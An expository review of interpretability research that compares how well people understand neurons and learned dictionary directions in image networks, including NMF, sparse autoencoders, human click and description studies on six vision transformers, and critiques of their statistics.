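Now compare two networks. Let $m$ be the share of neurons that mix features, $s_c$ the average score for clear neurons and $s_m$ the average for mixed ones. The network's neuron score is

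$$S = (1-m)\,s_c + m\,s_m$$

If a network has no mixed neurons and people recognize its features 85% of the time, its neurons score 85%. Another network with clearer features ($s_c$ = 95%) also averages 85% if half of its neurons are mixed and score 75%. The two networks tie on neurons, although people would recognize the second network's features 10 percentage points more often.

Neurons are not arbitrary directions in a network's activation space, so they are a fairly strong baseline for judging learned directions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counted the distinct visual concepts that units detect in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Randomly rotating the layer's activation space reduced the count by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it less.

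### How dictionary learning finds directions

Dictionary learning starts from a table of activations. Each of its $n$ rows is an image, each of its $p$ columns is a neuron, and the method tries to rebuild every row by adding up a few entries from a list of $k$ directions, the dictionary. In non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), the table $A$ has no negative entries, and the method looks for

$$\min_{Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0} \left\| A - Z D^\top \right\|_F$$

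where the $k$ columns of $D$ are the directions, row $i$ of $Z$ holds the amounts of each direction in image $i$, and the norm is the square root of the summed squared errors. A typical algorithm starts with random non-negative numbers, improves $Z$ while holding $D$ fixed, then improves $D$ while holding $Z$ fixed, and repeats until the error stops falling. The loss has no term for sparsity. But contributions can only add and never cancel, which tends to push many amounts to zero.

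In the example, the table might hold the parrot (8, 6, 0), the truck (8, 0, 6) and a picture of a parrot on a truck (16, 6, 6). With $k = 2$, NMF can rebuild all three exactly by using the parrot's row and the truck's row as directions. Apart from rescaling, no other pair of non-negative directions can do this, because any other mixture would need a negative entry somewhere. NMF therefore recovers feathers and wheels without labels for either.

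A sparse autoencoder solves a similar problem with a small network. For one activation vector $a$, it computes a code $z$ and a reconstruction $\hat a$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W(a - b) + c\right), \qquad \hat a = D z + b$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training adjusts the matrices $W$ and $D$ and the offsets $b$ and $c$. In the standard version, training minimizes

$$\| a - \hat a \|_2^2 + \lambda \| z \|_1$$

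over a large collection of activation vectors. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second charges for every bit of activity in the code, so that most entries end up at zero. The columns of $D$ have a fixed length, since otherwise the network could avoid the charge by shrinking the code and stretching the dictionary. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a set number of the largest entries of $z$. The dictionary usually has several times as many directions as the layer has neurons, because superposition implies more features than neurons.

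With either method, the unit is one column of the dictionary, and its activation for an image is the matching entry in the code. Researchers can rank photographs by this number and run the two-image choice task as before. An image's code entry can differ from its projection on the same direction. For example, the truck had a projection of 6.4 on the feather direction, but its feather code is zero because the wheel direction already accounts for its activations.

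NMF suits convolutional networks because ReLU removes their negative activations. Transformers have many negative activations, so studies of them generally use sparse autoencoders.

### People's scores for neurons and directions

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised March 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested both neurons and learned directions on people. They recruited 481 native English speakers through the online platform Prolific for three experiments, and 392 passed the checks. Each participant saw only neurons or only directions and completed 40 trials, each on a different unit.

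For ResNet-50, the researchers took 80 units from the nine-model study, spread over 43 layers. They replaced any raw convolution output with the same channel after batch normalization, because NMF needs the non-negative values available after that step. For VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014, they drew 80 neurons at random from 11 layers. Both networks were trained to predict ImageNet labels.

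They then built a partner for each neuron:

1. They found the 300 ImageNet validation photographs that excite the neuron most.
2. They ran NMF with ten directions on the activations of the neuron's whole layer for these photographs.
3. They chose the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 photographs.
4. They ranked 2,900 photographs (the 2,500 that excite the neuron most and the 400 that excite it least) by that direction.

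Colin and colleagues considered choosing the direction that matters most to the network's decisions, but rejected this as unfair because they had not chosen the neurons that way. A random choice would have put the learned directions at a disadvantage, since some of the ten probably capture only noise.

The experiments differ in the network and in the least exciting reference images. The first kept the original task. In the other two, to make elimination harder, the researchers chose images from the 400 least exciting photographs that had the same ImageNet labels as the strongly exciting references. If they found too few, they used broader categories. The table gives the average share of correct answers, with 95% intervals.

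| Network | Least exciting references | Neurons | Directions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | original task | 78.8 ± 1.5 | 83.5 ± 1.4 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-50 | matched labels | 76.2 ± 1.6 | 85.1 ± 1.4 | 8.9 |
| VGG16 | matched labels | 77.1 ± 1.6 | 81.5 ± 1.5 | 4.4 |

People did better with directions every time, and each gain is statistically significant. The gain of 8.9 points means that participants knew the answer in about 70% of trials with directions and 52% with neurons, after a correction for lucky guesses. That improvement is large, but just short of the 10 points that Zimmermann and colleagues treat as practically relevant.

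Matching the labels lowered the score for neurons but not for directions, as we would expect if elimination helps most when the strongly exciting images have no clear theme. The evidence is indirect because different people took part in the two ResNet-50 experiments. After looking through the trials, Colin and colleagues also judged that the matching only partly solved the problem.

### Depth, and the order of the two networks

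For directions, units in later layers scored higher in both networks, with a correlation between depth and score of 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of directions grows with depth. This is plausible, but testing the difference between the direction and neuron correlations, as for the CLIP-style models, gives a $z$ of about 1.7 for ResNet-50, 1.0 for VGG16 and 1.9 for the two combined, just under the usual threshold. Each direction has a matching neuron, so if the released answers are available, a sharper test would be to correlate each direction's gain over its neuron with depth.

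VGG16 (77.1%) and ResNet-50 (76.2%) are practically tied on neurons. On directions, ResNet-50 leads by 3.6 points (z = 2.14, one-sided p = 0.016). Replacing neurons with directions turned a near tie into a difference, as in the example with two networks at 85%.

This result may not hold for other units. The intervals in the table cover variation between participants, but not between the 80 sampled units. If units vary as much as in the pilot of the nine-model study, sampling them alone gives the difference a standard error of about 2.4 points. The 3.6-point lead is only about 1.5 standard errors, so another 80 units might shrink or reverse it. The difference in gains, 8.9 against 4.4 points, is firmer. Its 95% margin is about 3 points, though this also covers only variation between participants.

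Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's automatic scores, 89.27% for VGG16 and 87.40% for ResNet-50, are for neurons, and people's scores for neurons put the two networks in the same order. Colin and colleagues describe their result as contradicting the automatic scores, but the disagreement is between results for neurons and results for learned directions.

People understood VGG16's neurons about as well as ResNet-50's, even though VGG16 is as old as GoogLeNet, which led the nine-model study. This is weak evidence against the idea that older networks in general have clearer units.

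### Whether ResNet-50 really mixes more

Colin and colleagues explain ResNet-50's larger gain by stronger superposition. They measure how closely each direction $d$ lines up with a single neuron:

$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \|d\|_1 / \|d\|_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

The index is 1 if the direction uses one neuron and 0 if it uses all $p$ neurons equally. It averaged 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16, a highly significant difference (z = 6.01).

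The difference is small in practical terms. In a layer of 256 neurons, an index of 0.45 corresponds to a direction spread evenly over about 86 neurons, and 0.40 to one spread over 100. Both networks are far from one feature per neuron. The index also depends on layer width. A direction spread evenly over 100 neurons scores 0.40 in a layer of 256 and 0.58 in a layer of 512. The two networks' layers differ in width, which may account for part of the gap.

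A direction can also be spread across neurons without superposition. An essay by the AI company Anthropic uses coloured shapes to distinguish composition from superposition, two meanings of "distributed representation". If one neuron responds to red and another to squares, a learned direction for red squares uses both neurons, yet each neuron has a single clear meaning. The index would count this direction as poorly aligned. Showing that superposition caused ResNet-50's larger gain would require checking whether the gain is largest for the neurons whose partner directions are most spread out.

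### Clusters in a ResNet and principal components in AlexNet

Two other studies favour directions, but their human tests are weaker. Klindt and colleagues studied an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They used K-means clustering to group pictures with similar activations and took the centre of each group as a direction. They scored each unit by how similar the five pictures that activated it most were to one another, according to an image-similarity model.

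The cluster directions scored higher on this index than the neurons, and higher than directions from NMF, principal components or a sparse autoencoder. When the layer's 256 neurons were split into an easier and a harder half, directions found in the harder half scored about as well as those found in the easier half. This fits the idea that hard neurons contain recognizable features in mixed form.

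Klindt and colleagues did not ask people to judge directions. Their only human evidence is people's answers about neurons from the nine-model study, which they used to check their similarity measure. The measure agreed with those answers only moderately, and only in the early layers of ResNet-50, where it reached at most 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). So the study shows that a similarity model scores pictures along the new directions as more alike, and we have to infer that people would agree.

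Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, tested how well people understand AlexNet's neurons compared with its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most. For each neuron or component, they made a strip of images running from low to high activation. The 22 participants saw the strip beside a shuffled copy and were asked to choose the one with a coherent progression. In every layer, they did better on average with components than with neurons, most clearly in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

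This task improves on the two-image choice by covering a unit's whole range, not only the extremes. But it may favour components because the leading component has, by construction, at least as much variance as any neuron, so its strip may simply change more from one end to the other and be easier to put in order.

Dey and colleagues also measured completeness, or how much of a layer an explanation accounts for. In the first fully connected layer, 42 components account for 80% of the variance in activations, while reaching the same share takes 2,782 neurons. Someone with time to study only 50 units would therefore learn more about this layer from components. In most layers, removing the leading components also reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons.

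But a principal component does not always correspond to a single feature. With equal numbers of parrots and trucks from the example, the activations differ only in the second and third neurons, so the leading component has feathers at one end and wheels at the other. Principal components are always at right angles to each other, and the true directions for feathers and wheels are not, so no set of principal components can contain both.

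### What comes from the dictionary and what from the network

Learning a dictionary involves choices that using neurons doesn't, such as how many directions to learn. With a single direction, NMF would have to combine feathers and wheels, and with a hundred it might split feathers into parrots, ducks and feather boas. Narrower directions have reference images that look more alike, so scores could rise without any change to the network. Klindt and colleagues saw no such effect between 128 and 512 clusters, but Colin and colleagues used only one setting, ten directions from 300 photographs.

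The method used to find directions also matters, because two reasonable methods can give different accounts of the same activations. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, built an artificial layer of edge detectors that differed only in the frequency, angle and phase of the edges. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, recovered all three. Principal component analysis missed the angle, and NMF recovered none. The researchers judged the results by eye, and an artificial layer of 28 filters is very different from a deep layer of ResNet-50, so the experiment does not show that NMF fails there.

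Sparse autoencoders add two more choices, the strength of the sparsity penalty and the random starting weights. Colin and colleagues preferred NMF partly because it avoids sensitivity to these choices, and partly because a sparse autoencoder can learn directions with negative entries, which activations after ReLU cannot have. Human tests of sparse autoencoders on images are also slow. The user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) began with 21 participants and covered only two units of an autoencoder trained on a self-supervised model, one for bare branches and one for water, yet it took participants 25 minutes on average.

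The more serious objection is that a good score may come from the dictionary and not from what the network learned. NMF and clustering both group pictures with similar activations, which often look alike even if the network has learned nothing. Klindt and colleagues found a gap between neurons and cluster directions even in untrained networks. An untrained convolutional network still passes on colours and textures, so grouping its activations sorts photographs by appearance.

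Colin and colleagues estimated how strongly each unit affects the network's output for a class by multiplying the unit's activation by the output's sensitivity to it. Directions mattered as much as neurons in ResNet-50 and slightly more in VGG16, so both networks do use the information along these directions. This doesn't show that they represent each direction as a separate feature, because a blend of several important neurons would also score highly.

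The design may also favour directions in a subtler way. The photographs illustrating each direction came from a pool chosen for its partner neuron, made up almost entirely of the 5% of validation images that excite that neuron most. Participants therefore saw the direction's strongest images within that pool, which might look more uniform than its strongest images in the whole validation set. They also saw only the most common of the ten directions, and a full account of the neuron would need the others. Colin and colleagues propose dictionaries for whole layers as the next step.

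In some networks, neurons may also be better units than these results suggest. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that neurons in the feed-forward layers of language models are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. Sparse units aren't necessarily understandable to people, and the result is for language models rather than image models. But the nine-model study also took its transformer units from feed-forward layers.

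Comparing models requires a separate dictionary for each network, and one dictionary may fit its network better than another. A lower score could then mean less understandable features or a worse fit. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by reporting how much of the activations each dictionary reproduces, retraining the dictionaries with different seeds, and running the same procedure on an untrained copy of each network. The comparison of six vision transformers uses sparse autoencoders throughout and includes checks on the stability of its dictionaries.

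## Six vision transformers compared by pointing and describing

Sparse autoencoders deal with neurons that mix features, but people could still answer the two-image choice task by elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues used learned directions as units instead of neurons. They also replaced the choice task, asking participants either to click where a feature fires in a new photograph or to describe the feature in words.

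The comparison covered six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on category labels. The other four are foundation models, pretrained on very large data for general use: CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone. All are the size of ViT-B except ViT-S, whose layers are half as wide. People did best with ViT-B's features and much worse with those of some foundation models.

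The study is part of a wider programme. *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) argues that researchers have spent a decade comparing explanation methods and very little time comparing models, and that they have to measure human understanding rather than infer it.

### From a network to a set of features

For each network, Colin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the final list of numbers for each patch, using the 1.28 million ImageNet training images. Each autoencoder's dictionary has ten times as many directions as the list has numbers, which makes 3,840 for ViT-S and 7,680 for the others. The autoencoder keeps only the 38 largest entries of each patch's code. Unlike the nine-model study, this one does not cover earlier layers.

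To choose features, the researchers trained a linear ImageNet classifier on top of each frozen network. As in their study of learned directions, they measured a feature's importance as its activation times its sensitivity, so a feature with activation 4 and sensitivity 0.5 outranks one with activation 10 and sensitivity 0.1.

Colin and colleagues then sampled one image for each of the 559 broader categories that cover ImageNet's 1,000 labels and kept the three most important features for each image, which gives 1,677 trials per network. Because the images are the same for all six networks, people judge features that play a similar role in each, such as the one that matters most for recognizing a mud turtle. They left out features that fire on more than 10% of patches, which removed between 7 and 90 candidates per network.

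The same feature can be important for several images. The 1,677 trials cover 1,305 different features in ViT-B but only 545 in CLIP, so CLIP's score depends on fewer features, and those that matter for many images count several times.

Based on a pilot with 80 neurons from DINOv2, Colin and colleagues chose to test many features with few answers each rather than few features with many answers. In simulations, the average of a random 60 of these neurons was within about 0.006 of the average of all 80, on a scale from 0 to 1. This understates the error for the whole network, because the 60 neurons are part of the 80 they are compared with. The spread in their other simulations implies an error of about 0.013 when 60 neurons are sampled from the whole network. The choice was still sensible, since the main experiment covers hundreds of features per network.

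### What participants saw

In both tasks, participants saw a feature explained with a synthesized image that excites it, nine photographs that excite it strongly, and a heatmap of each photograph showing where the feature fires. The heatmaps are made with RISE, a method that repeatedly covers random parts of a photograph and records the feature's response each time. Regions that tend to be visible when the response is strong get high values.

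Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 native English speakers through Prolific and paid each $2.95 for 10 to 13 minutes. They kept the 377 who passed at least four of six practice trials, answered all four catch trials correctly, and finished within three standard deviations of the average time.

These participants gave about 13,400 of the more than 15,000 responses, and 4,470 of theirs were descriptions. That leaves about 8,900 clicks, or 1,500 per network. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), a short conference paper about the clicks alone, reports 228 participants, about 40 per network. In most of the networks a feature received only one or two clicks, so the data can describe a network but hardly any single feature.

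### Scoring one click

Localizability is the score for clicks. Colin and colleagues compute a RISE heatmap for the new photograph, smooth it, and look up its value $v$ where the participant clicked. They convert $v$ to $p$, the share of pixels whose value is no higher than $v$. They do the same for the heatmap's mean value, which gives $p_\mu$. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 - 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{p_\mu - p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

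so a click on a spot of average activation scores 0.5, and the hottest pixel scores 1.

Suppose a feature fires on turtle shells and its heatmap is concentrated, so that the mean value exceeds 80% of the pixels. A participant clicks near the edge of the shell, on a pixel that exceeds 95% of the others. The score is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{0.95 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = 0.875$$

A click on the mud, at the 60th percentile, scores 0.375. For a diffuse feature whose mean value is at the 50th percentile, clicks at the 95th and 60th percentiles would score 0.95 and 0.60.

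In the first version of the study, from May 2026, Colin and colleagues state that random clicks score 0.5 on average. This is true only for some features. A random click is equally likely to land at any percentile, so its expected score is

$$0.25\,p_\mu + 0.75\,(1 - p_\mu) = 0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$$

which is 0.5 for the diffuse feature but 0.35 for the turtle shell. The revised version drops the statement and ties 0.5 to the mean activation. At any given percentile, a click scores lower the more concentrated the heatmap is. This flaw in the scale would hold back networks with concentrated features, so it can't explain why those networks came out on top.

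More seriously, people do not click at random. Someone who has understood nothing about a feature will probably click on the main object, and will score well whenever the feature fires there. A similar strategy was right 63% of the time in the earlier task with covered patches. Colin and colleagues report a control with uninformative reference images for the two-image choice task but not for the clicking task. If ViT-B's important features lie on the main object more often than DINOv2's, part of its lead could come from this habit. Repeating the clicking task with nine photographs from the middle of each feature's ranking would measure how much of the lead does.

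### Scoring a description

For semanticity, participants wrote a one-sentence description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues sorted each network's features by localizability into ten equal groups and drew about 30 from each group to cover the whole range of difficulty. With 300 features and 900 planned trials per network, about three people described each feature.

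Plausibility measures whether a description fits the pictures. Colin and colleagues cut a square of 96 × 96 pixels around the hottest point of each of the nine photographs, and let CLIP turn the nine crops and the description into vectors. If $t$ is the vector for the text and $v_i$ the vector for crop $i$, the score is

$$P = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} \cos(t, v_i)$$

Cosine similarities between texts and pictures are low in CLIP even when the two match. Here they range from 0.13 to 0.35, and a description paired with the pictures of another feature averages 0.19. Scores on the crops favor specific descriptions. For one feature, "stingray's bulging eyes" scores 0.29 on the crops and "stingray" scores 0.261, while both score 0.312 on the other version of the pictures.

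Agreement measures how similarly people describe the same feature. A language model turns each description into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of descriptions of that feature. If two people write "feathers" and "a parrot's plumage" and a third writes "bright stripes", the third description lowers the average. People can also agree on a wrong interpretation, which is why the study also measures plausibility.

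Colin and colleagues acknowledge that an image-text model has its own biases. Such models are good at recognizing common objects, so they may score descriptions of object features higher than descriptions of textures or layouts. Using the same scorer for every network does not remove this bias, because some networks may have more object features than others.

### The results

The table gives the median for localizability, plausibility and agreement, and the average for confidence. Localizability is in points out of 100.

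| Measure | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B leads every foundation model on localizability, plausibility and agreement. If the mean of a typical heatmap is at the 60th percentile, the median click on a ViT-B feature lands on a spot hotter than 89% of the picture, compared with 77% for DINOv2. SigLIP's descriptions fit about a quarter less well than ViT-B's when measured from the chance level of 0.19, though the raw differences in plausibility are small.

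ViT-S matches CLIP and DINOv3 on localizability and beats both on the other two measures. The paper's first version claimed that every foundation model fell below the supervised baselines. The revised version limits this to networks the size of ViT-B, and the table supports that narrower claim better.

Colin and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the differences from ViT-B, but their tests treat all clicks as independent, although each participant made about 40. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), a workshop paper with the same task, used a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between images. It found no significant difference between DINOv3, which scored 78.1, and DINOv2, which scored 71.2. ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 in the six-model study is slightly smaller, at 6.4 points, so it might not be significant under that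 model either.

As in the nine-model study, features differ far more than networks do. The test statistic for localizability (a Kruskal-Wallis $H$ of 118.4) implies that the choice of network explains only about 1.3% of the variance in the ranks of the clicks:

$$\frac{H}{N-1} \approx \frac{118.4}{8{,}900} \approx 0.013$$

The share is about 6.6% for plausibility. Noise in single clicks makes it look smaller than it would be for well-measured features. But people who know only which of these networks a feature comes from can predict very little about whether they will understand it.

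Confidence is also a poor guide to how well people understand the units. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Across descriptions, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30).

### The one comparison of size

ViT-S and ViT-B were both trained on category labels, have the same patch size, and reach almost the same accuracy with a linear classifier (78.2% and 78.9%). The main difference is that ViT-B is twice as wide. It scores 5.7 points higher on localizability and 0.026 higher on agreement, and the two tie on plausibility.

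This is the best evidence so far that larger networks may have units that people understand better, though Colin and colleagues hardly comment on it. The nine-model study found no such gain with WideResNet-50, but only some of the sampled layers were wider. Here the tested layer doubles in width, which is the change the superposition argument is about.

But the evidence comes from only one pair of networks, with one training run each. The autoencoder's dictionary doubled along with the layer, so some of the gain could come from having more directions to choose from. Superposition also predicts a smaller gain for directions than for neurons, because a shortage of neurons should affect directions less. Colin and colleagues list scale among the limits of their study, because all the foundation models are the size of ViT-B and the gap to supervised networks could shrink or reverse in larger ones.

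### How well ViT-B's lead holds up

A heatmap is only an estimate of where a feature fires, so Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks again with heatmaps from HSIC. This method also covers parts of the image, but it measures the statistical dependence between the covered regions and the feature's response. They also trained a second autoencoder for each network from a different random start. They called a feature stable if its cosine similarity to some direction in the second dictionary was above 0.5, and recomputed localizability for stable features alone. The last column gives the share of activation variance that the autoencoder reproduces.

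| Network | RISE heatmaps | HSIC heatmaps | Stable features only (RISE) | Share of stable features | Variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 86.4 | 80.4% | 72% |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 80.2 | 64.6% | 71% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 76.4 | 50.1% | 73% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 79.1 | 50.7% | 82% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 74.3 | 76.6% | 90% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 69.8 | 83.7% | 80% |

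With HSIC heatmaps, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and its lead over CLIP from 6.3 to 1.6. ViT-S drops below both DINOv3 and CLIP. Colin and colleagues conclude that the models' broad order holds, and they report a rank correlation of 0.714 between the two sets of scores (p = 0.11). But the claim that supervised networks beat foundation models depends on the comparisons that changed. ViT-B keeps large leads over SigLIP (16 points), DINOv2 (9 points) and ViT-S (4.6 points).

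The HSIC scores aren't necessarily more accurate than the RISE scores. Participants learned each feature from RISE heatmaps, so scoring them against another method penalizes them for following their examples, and scores fell by 6 to 14 points for all six networks. If HSIC heatmaps are noisier for some networks, the drops would differ for reasons unrelated to how well people understood the features. The results suggest that the choice of heatmap matters about as much as the difference between ViT-B and the two best foundation models.

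The results depend less on the autoencoder's random start. Restricting the scores to stable features changed them by at most 3.3 points and swapped only CLIP and DINOv3 in the ranking, which were practically tied. However, half of the features in these two networks have no counterpart in the second dictionary, even at a lenient threshold of 0.5 cosine similarity (directions 60 degrees apart). A different random start would have given participants many different features to judge for CLIP and DINOv3.

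Colin and colleagues also rule out better autoencoders as the explanation for the supervised networks' results, since those networks' autoencoders reproduce the least variance. Across the six networks, localizability falls as reproduced variance rises, with a correlation of about −0.76. One possible reason is that the hard-to-understand part of ViT-B's activations is in the 28% that its autoencoder misses, which nobody tested people on. With six networks this is a guess, but if it is right, ViT-B is harder to understand than it looks.

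The plausibility results are the most robust. Colin and colleagues rescored all 4,470 descriptions with six other image-text models, and both supervised networks scored higher than all four foundation models every time. SigLIP's features came last even when SigLIP was the scorer. The order of the other three foundation models is less certain. CLIP ranks first among them with most scorers but falls well below DINOv2 and DINOv3 with BLIP. The alternative models' scores for single descriptions correlate with the original scores at 0.74 to 0.94 according to the paper's text, but at 0.70 to 0.91 according to its table. Using whole photographs or crops of other sizes made little difference.

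### ImageNet at every stage

The study used ImageNet photographs to train the autoencoders, ImageNet labels to decide which features matter, and 559 ImageNet images to anchor the selection. This may favour networks that learned ImageNet labels, but the study does not test that possibility.

Colin and colleagues took their supervised networks from timm, a widely used library of image models, but do not say which versions. The library's standard ViT-B models have usually been trained on ImageNet's labels. Hugging Face's *Vision Transformer (base-sized model)* describes one trained on 14 million images in 21,843 categories, and then on the million images in ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Hugging Face's *Model card for vit_base_patch16_224.augreg2_in21k_ft_in1k* lists another trained in the same two stages. Whichever version Colin and colleagues used, it very probably finished its training on the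 task that later determined which features people saw.

A network trained to recognize mud turtles is likely to have a feature for them, and the linear classifier will rank that feature first for a picture of a mud turtle. People can easily point to the turtle and name it. DINOv2 never learned these labels, so the classifier may have to identify a mud turtle by combining features for textures, shapes and backgrounds, which are harder to name from nine photographs. CLIP may also have clear features for logos, maps or printed text, but these matter little for any ImageNet category, so participants would not have seen them.

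Selecting features by importance is still reasonable for understanding a network's decisions on ImageNet, but it is a weaker basis for general claims about how understandable a foundation model is. The checklist attached to the first version names the choice of decision-relevant features as a source of bias, although the discussion of limitations does not go into it. One could test the effect by selecting features with a different task, such as labelling the regions of street scenes, which none of the six networks learned to do.

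This also weakens Colin and colleagues' explanation of the gap. They argue that neither captions nor self-supervised learning can be the cause, because networks of both kinds do worse than ViT-B, and conclude that the common factor is "foundation-style pretraining itself". They suggest that these networks may develop superhuman features, which work well but make little sense to people. But none of the four networks learned ImageNet's categories, which could also explain the gap, and the data fit both explanations.

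### Accuracy, locality and human similarity judgments

Colin and colleagues then asked which properties of a network go along with understandable features. They used three tests of performance and also measured how concentrated each network's heatmaps are, a property they call locality. Their first measure of locality was the index $H$ from the study of learned directions, computed over pixels instead of neurons, so that 1 means a single pixel holds all the activation. Their second was how well the heatmaps compress as image files, because scattered activity compresses badly.

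They also compared each network with people on odd-one-out judgments, in which a person sees three images and picks the one least like the others. Coarse judgments concern broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or grass. Fine judgments concern details, such as differences between two butterfly species. The table gives the correlations across the six networks, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05. THINGS, Levels and NIGHTS are collections of human judgments.

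| Property of the network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Labelling regions of a scene (segmentation) | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping patches of the same object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Locality of the heatmaps | 0.91* | 0.99* | 0.82* |
| Compressed size of the heatmaps | −0.64 | −0.52 | −0.88* |
| Coarse judgments (THINGS) | 0.84* | 0.85* | 0.85* |
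| Coarse judgments (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Intermediate judgments (Levels) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Fine judgments (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Fine judgments (Levels) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Looking at the same regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Colin and colleagues conclude from the first three rows that performance and interpretability are uncorrelated and that the gap is not a trade-off for capability. Six networks are too few to show this. A correlation across six points has to reach about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant, so if the true correlation were −0.6, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in five. The 95% interval for the −0.48 correlation between accuracy and localizability runs from about −0.93 to 0.54. All six correlations with accuracy and segmentation are negative, and four lie between −0.5 and −0.8. These results are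 compatible with both no relationship and a strong trade-off.

Comparing DINOv2 with DINOv3 gives a better argument. They have nearly the same accuracy (84.0% and 83.9%) but differ by 8.6 points on localizability. If that gap is real, accuracy alone doesn't determine how well people can locate a network's features.

The positive findings also need caution. The table contains 33 correlations, so one or two would be significant by chance even if nothing were related. Seven are significant, but only the link between locality and plausibility (p < 0.001) remains so after a strict correction for 33 tests. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that with six networks they can't separate locality from coarse similarity. The supervised networks score fairly high on both, so either property could be a proxy for the other, or for training on labels.

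RISE heatmaps also determine a feature's locality, the score of each click, and where the crops for plausibility are cut. If RISE produces cleaner heatmaps for some networks than for others, all three measures would be higher for those networks. Agreement depends on RISE only through what participants saw, and of the three scores it has the weakest correlation with locality (0.82). Recomputing locality from HSIC heatmaps would test this directly.

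### What kind of correlation it is

Colin and colleagues say that the coefficients are Spearman's, which compare the ranks of the networks. With six networks and no ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{6 \times (6^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum d_i^2}{35}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between network $i$'s two ranks. The sum of the squared differences is always even, so the highest possible values are 1, 0.943, 0.886 and 0.829. No untied ranking can give 0.91, 0.99, 0.84 or 0.85.

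The conference paper helps explain this, because in it Colin and colleagues label the same −0.48, −0.41 and 0.84 as $r$ and print accuracy and similarity scores for each network. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores rather than their ranks, reproduces all three values. Other values, such as the 0.714 for the two heatmap methods, are rank correlations, so the study apparently mixes the two kinds.

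Using ranks changes the conclusions. Localizability's correlation with accuracy becomes about −0.75, and its correlation with coarse judgments becomes about 0.77, which is no longer significant (p ≈ 0.07). The property that supposedly predicts interpretability and the one that doesn't then have almost equally strong correlations, with opposite signs. The rank correlations are also sensitive to small differences. CLIP and DINOv3 are only 0.1 points apart on localizability, and if they changed places, the two values would be about −0.55 and 0.60. Readers can't yet recompute the other rows, because the study doesn't include the locality scores, and Colin and colleagues had not released their data when the first version appeared. They promised to release it once a venue accepts the paper.

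### DINOv3 and the fine-tuned DINOv2

Colin and colleagues describe DINOv3 as the encouraging exception among foundation models. Its training explicitly promotes local features, and it combines high accuracy with one of the best localizability scores of the four. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that it scores well because of this training objective. In the revised version, they wrote only that the pattern is consistent with that explanation.

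The softer wording is right, because CLIP scores about the same on localizability (79.7 against 79.6) without such an objective, and DINOv3 is no better than DINOv2 on plausibility. DINOv3 also differs from DINOv2 in the amount and filtering of its data, its patch size and other parts of its training.

The workshop paper's experiment is cleaner because it compares a network with a modified copy of itself. Colin and colleagues tested a DINOv2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on NIGHTS to make its similarities between images match people's fine judgments more closely. They used the same click task for all three networks in the table, with 119 participants in total.

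| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Match with fine judgments (NIGHTS) | Localizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.0% | 86.8% | 71.2 |
| DINOv3 | 83.9% | 87.8% | 78.1 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 77.0% | 95.5% | 86.8 |

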